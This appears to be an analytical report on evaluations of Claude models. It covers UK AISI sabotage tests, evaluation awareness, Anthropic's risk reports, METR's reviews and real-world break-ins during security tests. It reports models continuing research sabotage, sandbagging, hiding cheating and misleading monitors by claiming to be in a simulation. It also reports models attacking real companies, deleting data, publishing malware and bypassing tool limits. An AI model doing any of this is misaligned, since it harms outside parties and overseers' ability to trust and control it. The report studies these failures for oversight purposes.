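UK AISI was unsure what its results imply for real use, but considered the rise to 14% noteworthy. In a laboratory that runs several models, one may take over a session that another has already corrupted. A model may also slip gradually into bad behaviour, for example because it misread what the user wanted, and it is safer if the model stops once it notices. UK AISI also suggested that models which continue sabotage may be more likely to start it in untested situations, though it had no evidence either way.

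The true risk after a model has started sabotage by itself could be higher than 14%. In a separate experiment on destructive coding, Anthropic found that models were more likely to continue destructively from sessions they had produced themselves. It attributed this to a selection effect, because each of those sessions came from a model that had already behaved badly at that point. UK AISI's histories came from a separate model, so they lack this effect.

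Kirk and colleagues also measured what they call prefill awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it did not write the earlier part of a session. It was low in all four models, which makes it unlikely that Claude continued the sabotage because it had recognised the setup and was playing along.

### Whether Claude knew it was being tested

All these results depend on Claude behaving in the tests as it would in real work. In the first study, Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. The figures for Opus 4.5 Preview were 12.7% and 17.1%. Models often raised the possibility and then carried on as if the situation were real, so a mention doesn't mean that the model acted on the suspicion. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but UK AISI couldn't read its full reasoning.

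A model may suspect it is being tested because the environment looks fake or because the task looks like something only a tester would ask for. To separate these causes, the researchers had the evaluator simulate tasks from records of their own staff using Claude Code. They then showed models a real session and a simulated one and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than guessing, and the best was right 62% of the time.

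The models could reliably tell simulated sessions from real ones when the simulation was a sabotage scenario. The simulation itself was convincing, but the subject of the scenarios revealed that they were tests. This is hard to fix because changing a model's attitude to its own survival is a sensitive task in any setting. It would be less of a problem if real safety research raised the same suspicion, since the model would then treat tests and real research alike.

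Evaluation awareness also makes one of the best results from April harder to interpret. The pre-release Opus 4.7 never continued sabotage, but it mentioned being tested notably often. The later figure of 1% for the released model is more reassuring, because by then UK AISI had made its scenarios more realistic and the models hardly ever mentioned a test.

The new methods used the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words, which Anthropic gave UK AISI but doesn't offer publicly. They largely removed Mythos 5's remarks about being tested, which appeared in none of the unprompted scenarios and only 1.3% of the continuation ones. But the model could still often recognise a test. When the institute asked it to tell real sessions from simulated copies, it was right 84% of the time, compared with 78% for Opus 4.8, 72% for Mythos Preview and 60% for Opus 4.7.

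A model that can spot a test when asked may still not think about whether it is being tested while working. But UK AISI could not rule out that Mythos 5 recognised the tests without saying so and behaved better because of it. If a model did this in 80% of the 297 scenarios, only about 59 would show how it acts when it believes the work is real, and the 1% limit would rise to about 5%. In its August 2026 risk argument, Anthropic listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

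Anthropic can check more directly whether a model recognises a test without saying so, because it can see inside the model. It monitored activations for signs of evaluation awareness during training, and it also suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested to see how its behaviour changed. The suppression used steering, one of the techniques the company had named for its hidden limits in June. Outside testers who can only send requests and read the results can't run these checks.

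Awareness can also make behaviour worse. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, found that Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then fixed prices anyway. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise against dismissing such results on the grounds that the model knew nobody would be hurt. They studied a UK AISI security test in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people, and found in replications that it often decided without good reason that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A model's belief that it is in a simulation is therefore a poor reason to dismiss its behaviour, because it may form the same belief during real work.

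### Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic measures refusals more simply than UK AISI does. It sends Claude single requests for help with code that has a clear use in AI safety research and counts how often Claude declines. Mythos 5 had the lowest refusal rate of any model the company had tested. Fable 5's rate was slightly higher but still lower than those of all the older models. The two models share weights, so the difference must come from Fable's extra safeguards or from chance.

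This agrees with UK AISI's finding that Mythos 5 refuses less than its predecessors. But a one-message test can show only whether Claude will start a task, and partial refusals appear later, when a long task reaches the part that triggers them.

Anthropic tests for sabotage mainly with an automated audit. One Claude model invents situations for the tested model and plays the other roles, while a second judges how the tested model behaved. The company ran about 2,900 of these investigations on Mythos 5. These included 86 scenarios that began with real internal sessions, chosen because they offered particularly good opportunities to subvert Anthropic and its safety work. Mythos 5 scored very low on signs of intent to undermine its users or Anthropic, similar to Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8.

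The real sessions are an advantage over UK AISI's tests, where a language model has to make up the details of Anthropic's systems. The weakness is that Claude models filled every role. The investigators were a version of Opus 4.8 without harmlessness training and Mythos 5 itself, and the judge was Mythos Preview. If Claude models all fail to recognize some kinds of sabotage, this audit would probably miss them too. UK AISI's first study partly had the same problem, because it used Sonnet 4.5 as the evaluator.

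Anthropic has tested whether its audits can catch a saboteur. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic and gave them to an auditor, along with two harmless ones. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and accused neither of the others. This is useful evidence that a model that passes such an audit is less likely to be a saboteur. But with only three saboteurs in the test, an auditor who catches just 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about one time in twenty. The researchers also had not trained these models to hide what they were doing, so the result does not cover saboteurs that have been trained to hide.

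Some of Anthropic's other tests cover carelessness, which can mislead a researcher just as badly. In one, Claude analyses data with a flawed script, such as one that counts people with no recorded age as zero years old. Opus 4.8 corrected this flaw and told the user. Mythos 5 mentioned it and offered a fix, but kept the zeros and described them as the script's "convention". Mythos 5 noticed the problem in every such test, but was generally less explicit than Opus 4.8 about calling it a mistake. Anthropic treats such failures as possible alignment failures because there is no clear line between missing an error and ignoring it.

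Anthropic's check for sandbagging covers dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, rather than research. In that check, a version of Mythos 5 sometimes considered underperforming on the hazardous biology tasks mentioned earlier. A model that openly considers this is fairly easy to catch, but if it holds back without any sign, its lower score looks the same as a lack of ability. The biology results also can't show whether Claude sandbags on safety research, because a model might object morally to weapons work but not to AI research, or the reverse.

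### UK AISI's access

UK AISI is a government body that sells no models, and it chose its own tests. It tested pre-release versions of Opus 4.5, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic could in principle have acted on the findings before launch. It could also read the models' full reasoning, which it needed to measure concealment. Anthropic published the unflattering results too, as it did with the institute's tests of the safeguards.

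But Anthropic decides what the institute may see. In September 2026 it released Mythos 5.1 without giving UK AISI access beforehand. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of Anthropic's models. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision had caused concern in the British government. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and others.

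Only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at the time, but Ticong points out that UK AISI had been allowed to test Mythos 5 under similar restrictions. The restrictions alone therefore don't seem to explain the decision. The lack of a test mattered particularly for research sabotage, because Mythos 5 had just produced the highest continuation rate the institute had measured, which made its successor the obvious model to test next.

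The exclusion seems to have been temporary. Mowshowitz, reviewing the system card for Mythos 5.2 in November, lists a section on UK AISI's testing.

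## Anthropic's sabotage risk reports and METR's reviews

UK AISI's tests show how Claude behaves in one family of scenarios. In its risk reports, Anthropic combines results like these with other evidence to argue that its models are unlikely to help cause a catastrophe by misbehaving. METR reviewed the pilot report in October 2025 and the misalignment section of the August 2026 report a year later. It agreed both times that the risk was low, but in the later review it doubted much of the support Anthropic had offered.

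### The argument in the 2025 pilot

Each report describes a threat, makes claims about the model's abilities, its inclinations and the safeguards around it, and then gives an overall judgement. In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) assessed the threat that Claude Opus 4 might act against its developers' wishes in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. It left out deliberate misuse by people and lesser faults such as flattery.

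It then described nine pathways by which sabotage could contribute to a catastrophe. For example, Opus 4 might hide a weakness in Anthropic's code for a later model to exploit, or poison the data used to train its successor. Seven of the nine mainly concern Claude's work inside Anthropic, where it gets powerful access first and could most affect the course of AI development.

Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work, and that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them. Some of the evidence came from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a harmless task while secretly carrying out a harmful one. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing first, it could not keep the secret task out of its reasoning. Anthropic admitted that the model might have done better with better prompting.

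Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across conversations, though it might still misbehave in rare situations. The company used automatic monitoring, review of code changes and ordinary security as safeguards, and called them incomplete.

These claims support one another because a saboteur must avoid detection almost every time. If Opus 4 made 50 attempts, each with a 5% chance of being noticed, Anthropic would have about a 92% chance of noticing at least one (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), and a handful of clear cases could lead it to withdraw or restrict the model. Weak monitoring can therefore be enough against a clumsy model. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It gave no probability because it thought the pathways were too poorly understood for its staff to agree on one.

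### Quiet underperformance on safety research

That reasoning works badly for the pathway Anthropic calls diffuse sandbagging, in which the model does slightly worse than it could on many safety research tasks. It might write buggy or slow code, recommend unpromising experiments, or give a wrong answer when a researcher asks what is causing a fault. Each act is easy, and a researcher who notices one will probably take it for an ordinary mistake. The model's difficulty is doing this very often without seeming much worse at safety work than at everything else.

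Anthropic listed five protections against this in the pilot:

| Protection | Anthropic's rating | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of inclination | Strong | Opus 4 was unlikely to have goals that would make it hold back so often |
| Limited dependence on AI | Moderate | People took part in all critical research and reviewed it |
| Monitoring | Weak | A model that sandbagged regularly would probably mention it somewhere |
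| Test of sandbagging skill | Weak | Opus 4 was only moderately good at hiding deliberate underperformance |
| Not disclosed | Weak | Anthropic removed this one from the public version |

Monitoring the model's reasoning is a weak safeguard here because the model may not need to reason about such simple choices. It could leave the obvious bug in place without writing down why, and the monitor would then find no sign of sabotage in its reasoning.

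Comparing how often Claude botches tasks in different subjects could help. If it normally botches 10% of its tasks but 15% of safety tasks, detecting the difference would take about 680 tasks of each kind, by the formula used earlier for June's hidden limits. Anthropic has plenty of tasks, but it would have more trouble finding safety tasks and other tasks of equal difficulty. Without that match, a five-point gap could simply mean that safety research is harder.

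Because the tests and monitors offered so little assurance, Anthropic relied on the continued role of its human researchers. It estimated that sandbagging was unlikely to more than triple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard. This estimate depends on how much of the work Claude does. Suppose, as an invented example, that Claude can make its own share of a project take ten times as long. The whole project would then take 2.8 times as long if Claude's share is 20% (0.8 + 0.2 × 10), and 9.1 times as long if it is 90%. Anthropic expected its dependence on AI to grow and warned that this part of its argument would weaken.

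In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR accepted that the pathway contributed little risk from Opus 4, but objected that Anthropic had focused on how well Claude carries out experiments and paid too little attention to its influence over which experiments people choose. A model that talks a team out of a promising idea may do more damage than one that triples the time an experiment takes, and there would be no bug to reveal the damage.

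By August 2026, Anthropic had given diffuse sandbagging a separate claim from the other reversible threats inside the company. It still judged catastrophic harm from diffuse sandbagging "likely to be mitigated". The separation makes sense because catching and reversing one bad act does little against thousands of small ones.

### How the argument changed in 2026

Anthropic published a *Sabotage Risk Report* covering only Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, and a company-wide Risk Report later that month. Both describe eight pathways, because Anthropic had dropped the one in which a model damages its developer by leaking secrets. In the pilot, the company had called that pathway the hardest to rule out, but also the furthest from a catastrophe.

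| | October 2025 pilot | Opus 4.6 report, February 2026 | Risk Report, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | Opus 4 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, "Model 2" |
| Ability | Unreliable on long, complex tasks; cannot reliably hide its reasoning | Limited hidden reasoning and long-term planning | Strong covert abilities are unlikely |
| Inclination | Stable dangerous goals are unlikely | Very low chance of consistent dangerous goals | Known misalignment should do little harm; severe, pervasive unknown misalignment is very unlikely |
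| Safeguards | Incomplete but useful | Enough to manage the remaining risk | Likely to prevent catastrophe in most cases, "somewhat likely" if misalignment is pervasive |
| Stated risk | Very low, not negligible | Very low, not negligible | Low |

Anthropic first had to change its claims about the model's ability, because Opus 4.6 could do many tasks that take a human specialist hours, though not with full reliability. Anthropic also used it heavily, both with and without a human operator. The company therefore relied more on claims about the model's inclinations. It argued that its training gave models little reason to develop dangerous goals, that its tests had found none in Opus 4.6, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.

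As one unusual piece of evidence for this, Anthropic had Opus 4.5 read the code for each training exercise and score, from 0 to 100, the danger that the exercise might reward a model for seeking power. No exercise scored above 18, apart from a small minority where the grader failed to run. This is a quick way to search a large body of code, but it relies on one Claude model to judge whether Anthropic is training the next one safely.

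Anthropic was also reassured by the lack of warning signs in earlier models. Opus 4.5 had seemed safe in wide use, and Opus 4.6 resembled it. The company acknowledged that it couldn't use this argument to declare all future models safe. Each model may differ only a little from the last, but the differences can add up until a new model is very unlike the one people originally studied. And if nobody notices a problem in one model, its apparent safety will be counted as evidence that the next is safe.

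The definition of sabotage grew broader at the same time. In the Opus 4.6 report, it includes altering the results of safety research "inadvertently", so an innocent mistake in an important place can count. But three of the report's four main claims concern dangerous goals, and showing that a model lacks such goals does little to rule out harm from carelessness. Ruling out that harm depends almost entirely on the safeguards and human review.

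In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview divided the relevant abilities into reasoning out of sight, keeping secrets, and acting carefully and decisively. This breakdown is more useful than a general statement that a model is unreliable, because a model might be poor at week-long projects and still be good at keeping a secret.

The August report goes further and treats some misalignment as a known fact. Anthropic argues that the expected harm from it is low, then considers misalignment it may have missed. It calls severe misalignment that affects the model's behaviour everywhere "very unlikely", based on four lines of evidence. By its own ratings, two of them make such misalignment "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support the stronger conclusion if they are fairly independent, but experience with earlier models and tests of the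 current ones both depend on Anthropic's ability to notice misalignment, so one blind spot would weaken both.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists some of Anthropic's less flattering disclosures, including that Claude's written reasoning was exposed to grading during training and that, in one instance, unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Grading the reasoning can teach a model to write what the grader likes, which makes the reasoning a poorer guide to what the model is doing. In the pilot, Anthropic had described moving away from such pressure on the reasoning.

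### The change from "very low" to "low"

SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the risk rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Anthropic said the evidence could still plausibly support a rating of "very low".

The new rating could plausibly mean that the models had become more dangerous, or that Anthropic had learned they were always more dangerous than it thought. The August report covers more capable models than those covered in February, including Model 2, a successor to Mythos 5 that Anthropic was already using heavily. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates one incident to January 2026 and traces it to an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic found the incident only in August, so it didn't know about it when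 it rated the risk from Opus 4.6 "very low" in February.

Without numbers, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how large the change was. METR also used the two grades loosely in its 2025 review, calling the risk "low" in the summary and "very low" later. The August rating is best read as a warning that Anthropic's confidence had fallen.

### What METR saw and disputed in the pilot

METR began its official review in August 2025 with a complete draft of the pilot and Anthropic's proposed redactions. It also received a draft internal review, sample data from alignment tests and evidence about Opus 4's abilities. METR then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that it had not trained the model to hide a relevant skill, and requested more detail on five subjects.

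One of those requests led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. The company had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. After METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. A reader with only the public text would have had no reason to ask for those details.

Some of METR's checks were limited. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, but managed only one interview before publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistency. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

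The redactions were fairly small and covered technical details of training, data filtering, differences between models and internal research. METR agreed that these details could help competitors or people trying to misuse the models, and judged the balance reasonable. Of the redacted material, only the comparison of Opus 4 with other models affected METR's assessment. Anthropic added a public description of that evidence at METR's suggestion.

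METR accepted the overall conclusion and the claim about unreliability on complex tasks, but only "mostly" agreed with the claims about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. Its main objection was that a model might act on bad motives by something like instinct. If training rewards a behaviour often enough, the model may produce it without writing out a plan. It could also recognise a test without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4 struggled to conceal complex reasoning has little bearing on either case.

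Anthropic and METR also disagreed about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by cheating on the task. Anthropic had penalised the cheating it caught, which might teach a model to hide its cheating. It reasoned that such a model would stop mentioning its cheating faster than it stopped cheating. Anthropic found that cheating and mentions of it fell together, which it considered reassuring. METR replied that nobody knows how fast each should fall in a model that is learning to hide its cheating, so the pattern is much weaker evidence than Anthropic supposed.

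At one stage, METR's drafts listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had corrected or clarified its report. METR also recommended that Anthropic do more to collect and document incidents, since finding none is good evidence only after a thorough search. The incident from January 2026 supports that advice.

### The reviews of the February reports

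METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report twice because Anthropic revised it. METR (2026) published both reviews on 12 March. One covered the 11 February version, and the other covered a version METR had received on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later version. The reviewers also saw private evidence, including five passages missing from the public version, and used METR's own measurements of how long a task Claude models can complete (METR, 2026).

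METR was more critical of the company-wide report, this time reviewing the section on automated research rather than the one on misalignment. Anthropic argued there that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic planned changes in response to the review process, and METR wrote an updated review to cover them.

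That review came out on 8 May, a month after Anthropic published its risk update on the stronger Mythos Preview. Careful reviews take time, but an assessment of Opus 4.6 has limited value once Anthropic has a stronger model.

### The October 2026 review

METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. The only material they had from Anthropic for the review was the internal version of the report. For the pilot, METR had also requested extra evidence and questioned staff.

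Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on trust in the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and lacked confidence that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk.

This last doubt may be the most serious. If Anthropic would have judged the risk "low" even for a dangerous model, the verdict adds little to what people already believed. The rise in August shows that the process can respond to known incidents, but not that it would respond to a model that had caused no known incidents.

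The private version of the report also led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because it contained examples that the company had withheld from the public. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since examples of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it.

For the pilot, by contrast, METR found the redactions reasonable and thought the public would gain little from the missing details. A company can justify each deletion on its own and still leave readers with the wrong impression. Anthropic could avoid this by stating, for each important deletion, whether the missing evidence makes the risk look higher or lower. METR could check these statements without revealing the details.

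Anthropic saw the review before publication, and after its feedback METR made minor changes to the wording and part of the methodology but none to the conclusions. Five days before the review came out, Anthropic announced that METR staff would get far more access than the reviewers had. Better access should help with the narrow base of evidence, but it does not address the finding that the August report fell well short of ruling out misalignment.

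### Accepting the conclusion but not the support

A reader can consistently agree that a risk is low while rejecting most of the reasons given for it. A catastrophe of this kind requires the model to be inclined towards sabotage, the model to be able to succeed, and the safeguards to fail. If any one of these is improbable enough, the risk is low regardless of the other two.

The table uses invented numbers to compare a reader who trusts Anthropic's whole argument with one who, like METR, relies mainly on the model's limits. Each percentage assumes that the conditions to its left hold, and the final column is their product.

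| Reader and model | Inclined to sabotage | Able to succeed | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting reader, limited model | 2% | 1% | 20% | 0.004% |
| Doubtful reader, limited model | 30% | 1% | 80% | 0.24% |
| Trusting reader, capable model | 2% | 50% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Doubtful reader, capable model | 30% | 50% | 80% | 12% |

With a limited model, both readers might write "low" in a report even though their estimates differ by a factor of 60, and the disagreement hardly matters in practice. With a capable model, the same factor separates a small risk from roughly a one in eight chance of catastrophe. METR's agreement therefore holds only while models are limited, which the word "low" does not show.

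The situation is worse than the table suggests, because greater ability also affects the other columns. A more capable model may get past safeguards that would have stopped its predecessor. UK AISI could not rule out that evaluation awareness influenced Mythos 5's results, and greater awareness would make Anthropic's evidence about the model's inclinations less reliable. Measurements of ability can also mislead if the model deliberately does badly.

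In the pilot, Anthropic gave three answers to that last worry. It had trained Opus 4 hard to perform well, which should make sandbagging difficult. A model that looked incompetent would also get less access and fewer chances for sabotage. Finally, reliability had improved gradually across models, so if Opus 4 was faking weakness, models must have gone quickly from being truly unreliable to hiding their skill. METR doubted the second answer, because a patient model might gain by appearing weak while it waits for a better opportunity. It also noted that training for reliability on short tasks might leave room to sandbag on long ones.

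In 2025, METR doubted that Anthropic could rule out the effects of evaluation awareness, but it found this less worrying because Opus 4's abilities were so limited. A year later, it used much the same reasoning for far stronger models. The argument may have been correct both times, but it will eventually fail if models keep improving. Anthropic warned in the pilot report that models might soon be able to subvert many of its tests and safeguards.

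This support shows signs of weakening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covers a different threat discussed in the same August report. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low for the models of 15 July, but it thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. A model that can speed up research can't necessarily sabotage it unnoticed, but a company is likely to give such a model more work and check less of it.

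For the next report, Anthropic would therefore need better evidence about its models' inclinations or its safeguards, even if nothing went wrong in the meantime. METR suggested in 2025 that Anthropic could get such evidence by testing its monitors against models trained to misbehave, or against incidents that people have already found. If these tests measured how often the monitors miss sabotage, reviewers could use that rate when they can no longer rely on the limits of the models' abilities.

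### How independent METR is

METR has depended on Anthropic for access, and the terms have changed from one review to the next.

| Review | Main private material | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Full draft, further documents, written answers, staff calls and one employee interview | Review before publication under a mutual nondisclosure agreement; no changes made |
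| Misalignment, October 2026 | The internal risk report only | Right to redact or veto the whole review; neither used |
| Automated research, November 2026 | The private risk report and extensive other data | Right to redact non-public information; used |

Anthropic chose all the private material for the October 2026 review by writing the report METR relied on. METR had more influence over the pilot because it could ask follow-up questions, but Anthropic decided what to provide in reply. Even the one employee interview came from a process Anthropic allowed, in which METR could privately contact volunteers and other staff.

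The veto is hard to defend. Anthropic did not use it, and a critical review appeared. But a reviewer who knows that the company can suppress a review may soften it in advance, and the public might not learn that a review had been suppressed. A right to remove trade secrets protects the company's legitimate interests without giving it control over the reviewer's conclusions.

*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes an arrangement announced on 15 October. Six METR staff received nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

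Even with the veto removed, METR may be unable to show much of the evidence for its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access, and METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, arguing that it could speed up other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing, which is an improvement, but they still have to trust METR's judgement of the redacted evidence, much of which METR thought had several plausible interpretations.

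Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued in September that it was too early to expect reviewers to "verify" safety the way auditors verify accounts. Companies don't make standard claims about loss of control that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. She concluded that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. The November redactions illustrate the problem, because other researchers can't learn from METR's reasoning, or find a mistake in it, without seeing the evidence.

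Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that similar ties could disqualify an accountant from an audit. He also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

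Gyges was writing before the October and November reviews, in which METR publicly criticised Anthropic's case and disagreed with it about the warning threshold. Those reviews make it harder to dismiss METR as a friendly reviewer, but his point about authority still holds. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank cannot end its supervision by withdrawing an invitation, as Anthropic can. METR can embarrass Anthropic or refuse to endorse a report, but it has no power of its own to demand a document or delay a model.

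METR's review of the pilot describes the nondisclosure agreement, the documents and the editing process, but does not mention whether anyone paid for the work. METR has since announced new funding for projects that include risk assessments and investigations of AI incidents. Its reviews would be easier to judge if each one stated, next to the statement on redactions, who funded it and what free services the company under review provided. A reviewer who takes no money from Anthropic still needs its permission to see the evidence, and a company can reward a lenient reviewer by inviting them back.

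## Unauthorised access during security tests and how Anthropic searched for it

OpenAI reported on 21 July 2026 that its models had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude had also broken into real organisations' systems. METR had urged Anthropic in 2025 to do more of this kind of searching. Anthropic published its findings about a week after starting the search, but it had missed a case and later withdrew part of its explanation.

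### What Claude did

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left Claude with internet access. Claude also ran without the public models' safeguards, as is usual when a company measures what a model can do.

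| Model | What it did outside the test | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target in four separate runs, copied user data and deleted a user's account | 30 July |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | 30 July |
| An unreleased research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system after its own target shut down | 30 July |
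| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outside party's machine and read someone's personal information | 9 September |

The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work.

### The July search

Anthropic began searching on 23 July and stopped all its security evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It reached two of the three affected organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

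Anthropic hadn't noticed either, because it did little monitoring of these tests. It acknowledged in August that it had relied largely on the test environment being set up correctly, and had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. It didn't say how large the sample was. A random 10% sample would have had about a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of missing all seven runs in the table.

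Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) said the company had reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The list was incomplete, although readers would naturally assume it covered all such runs. Anthropic explained in September that, to save time, it had used an AI agent to search for the relevant material, and that the agent had missed a set of transcripts with internet access. However careful the review was, it could not have found the fourth incident, because that transcript was not among those reviewed.

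Staff came across the missing set in August while gathering transcripts for METR's planned outside review. Preparing for the review thus helped to uncover an incident before METR began its investigation. The discovery also moved the date of the earliest known break-in from April back to January.

The July report also omitted that Opus 4.7 had destroyed some of a company's data by deleting a user's account. Anthropic disclosed the deletion in September. The July report said that the model had reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data, and called this the most serious impact of the three incidents.

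### The search of 481 million transcripts

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before. The new set included all transcripts from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, along with training exercises, sub-agent logs and many evaluations unrelated to security.

An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

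People could not have done the second stage themselves. At one minute each, 9.2 million transcripts would take one person more than 75 working years to read, and a minute is far too short for sessions like these, which contained 10 to 34 hours of active work.

The wider search makes it much less likely that Anthropic overlooked another serious case in its own records, but it could still have missed some. The search covered "many" of the evaluations unrelated to security, which suggests it left some out. It also apparently excluded tests that outsiders ran on their own systems, since it would otherwise have found the incident at UK AISI. The first stage set aside about 472 million transcripts, which Claude never reviewed. If a model ran a script that contacted a website without displaying the address, for example, the transcript might have shown no sign of internet access.

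Finding the four known incidents again is only modest evidence that the search worked, because a search that catches 47% of incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search, so they were probably easier to find than incidents of an unfamiliar kind.

### Using Claude to review Claude

A model that reviews another model's actions may be misled by that model's written reasoning. Anthropic showed this by running its usual monitor, which is based on Opus 4.8, on the three incidents from July. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

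Hiding the reasoning from the monitor doesn't always help, though. The monitor caught the unreleased research model only because the model's reasoning identified the harm. With only the actions to review, the monitor flagged nothing. A careful search would therefore review each transcript both with and without the reasoning. Anthropic doesn't say whether the search of 9.2 million transcripts did this, or which Claude model carried it out.

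The reviewer's shared origin is not necessarily the main problem, because the same model was much better at recognising evidence that systems were real when it hadn't already committed to a plan. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results that the original had received from outside systems, one at a time and without the rest of the session. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions.

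But fresh copies still share any blind spots common to Claude models, which is also a problem for Anthropic's automated audits. Anthropic could give a sample of the transcripts to another developer's model and compare the results. It could also hide invented incidents among the real transcripts and count how many the search finds. METR had suggested a similar test for the monitors.

Anthropic also used language models to grade many of its later experiments on the incidents. Its staff read flagged results but couldn't check every grade. The company therefore trusts comparisons between two versions of an experiment more than any single percentage, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually affect both versions in the same way.

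### The less severe cases reported in October

The September search reported no further cases "of similar or worse severity", which left open how many milder ones there were. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described some, in four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
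- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to avoid limits on Claude's tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and said they had "minimal real-world impact". But they weaken a reassurance it gave in September that the misbehaviour in the four break-ins was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the cases that Anthropic described in detail in October arose during tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms. Claude had no instruction to attack in these tasks, but it again got around obstacles to finish them.

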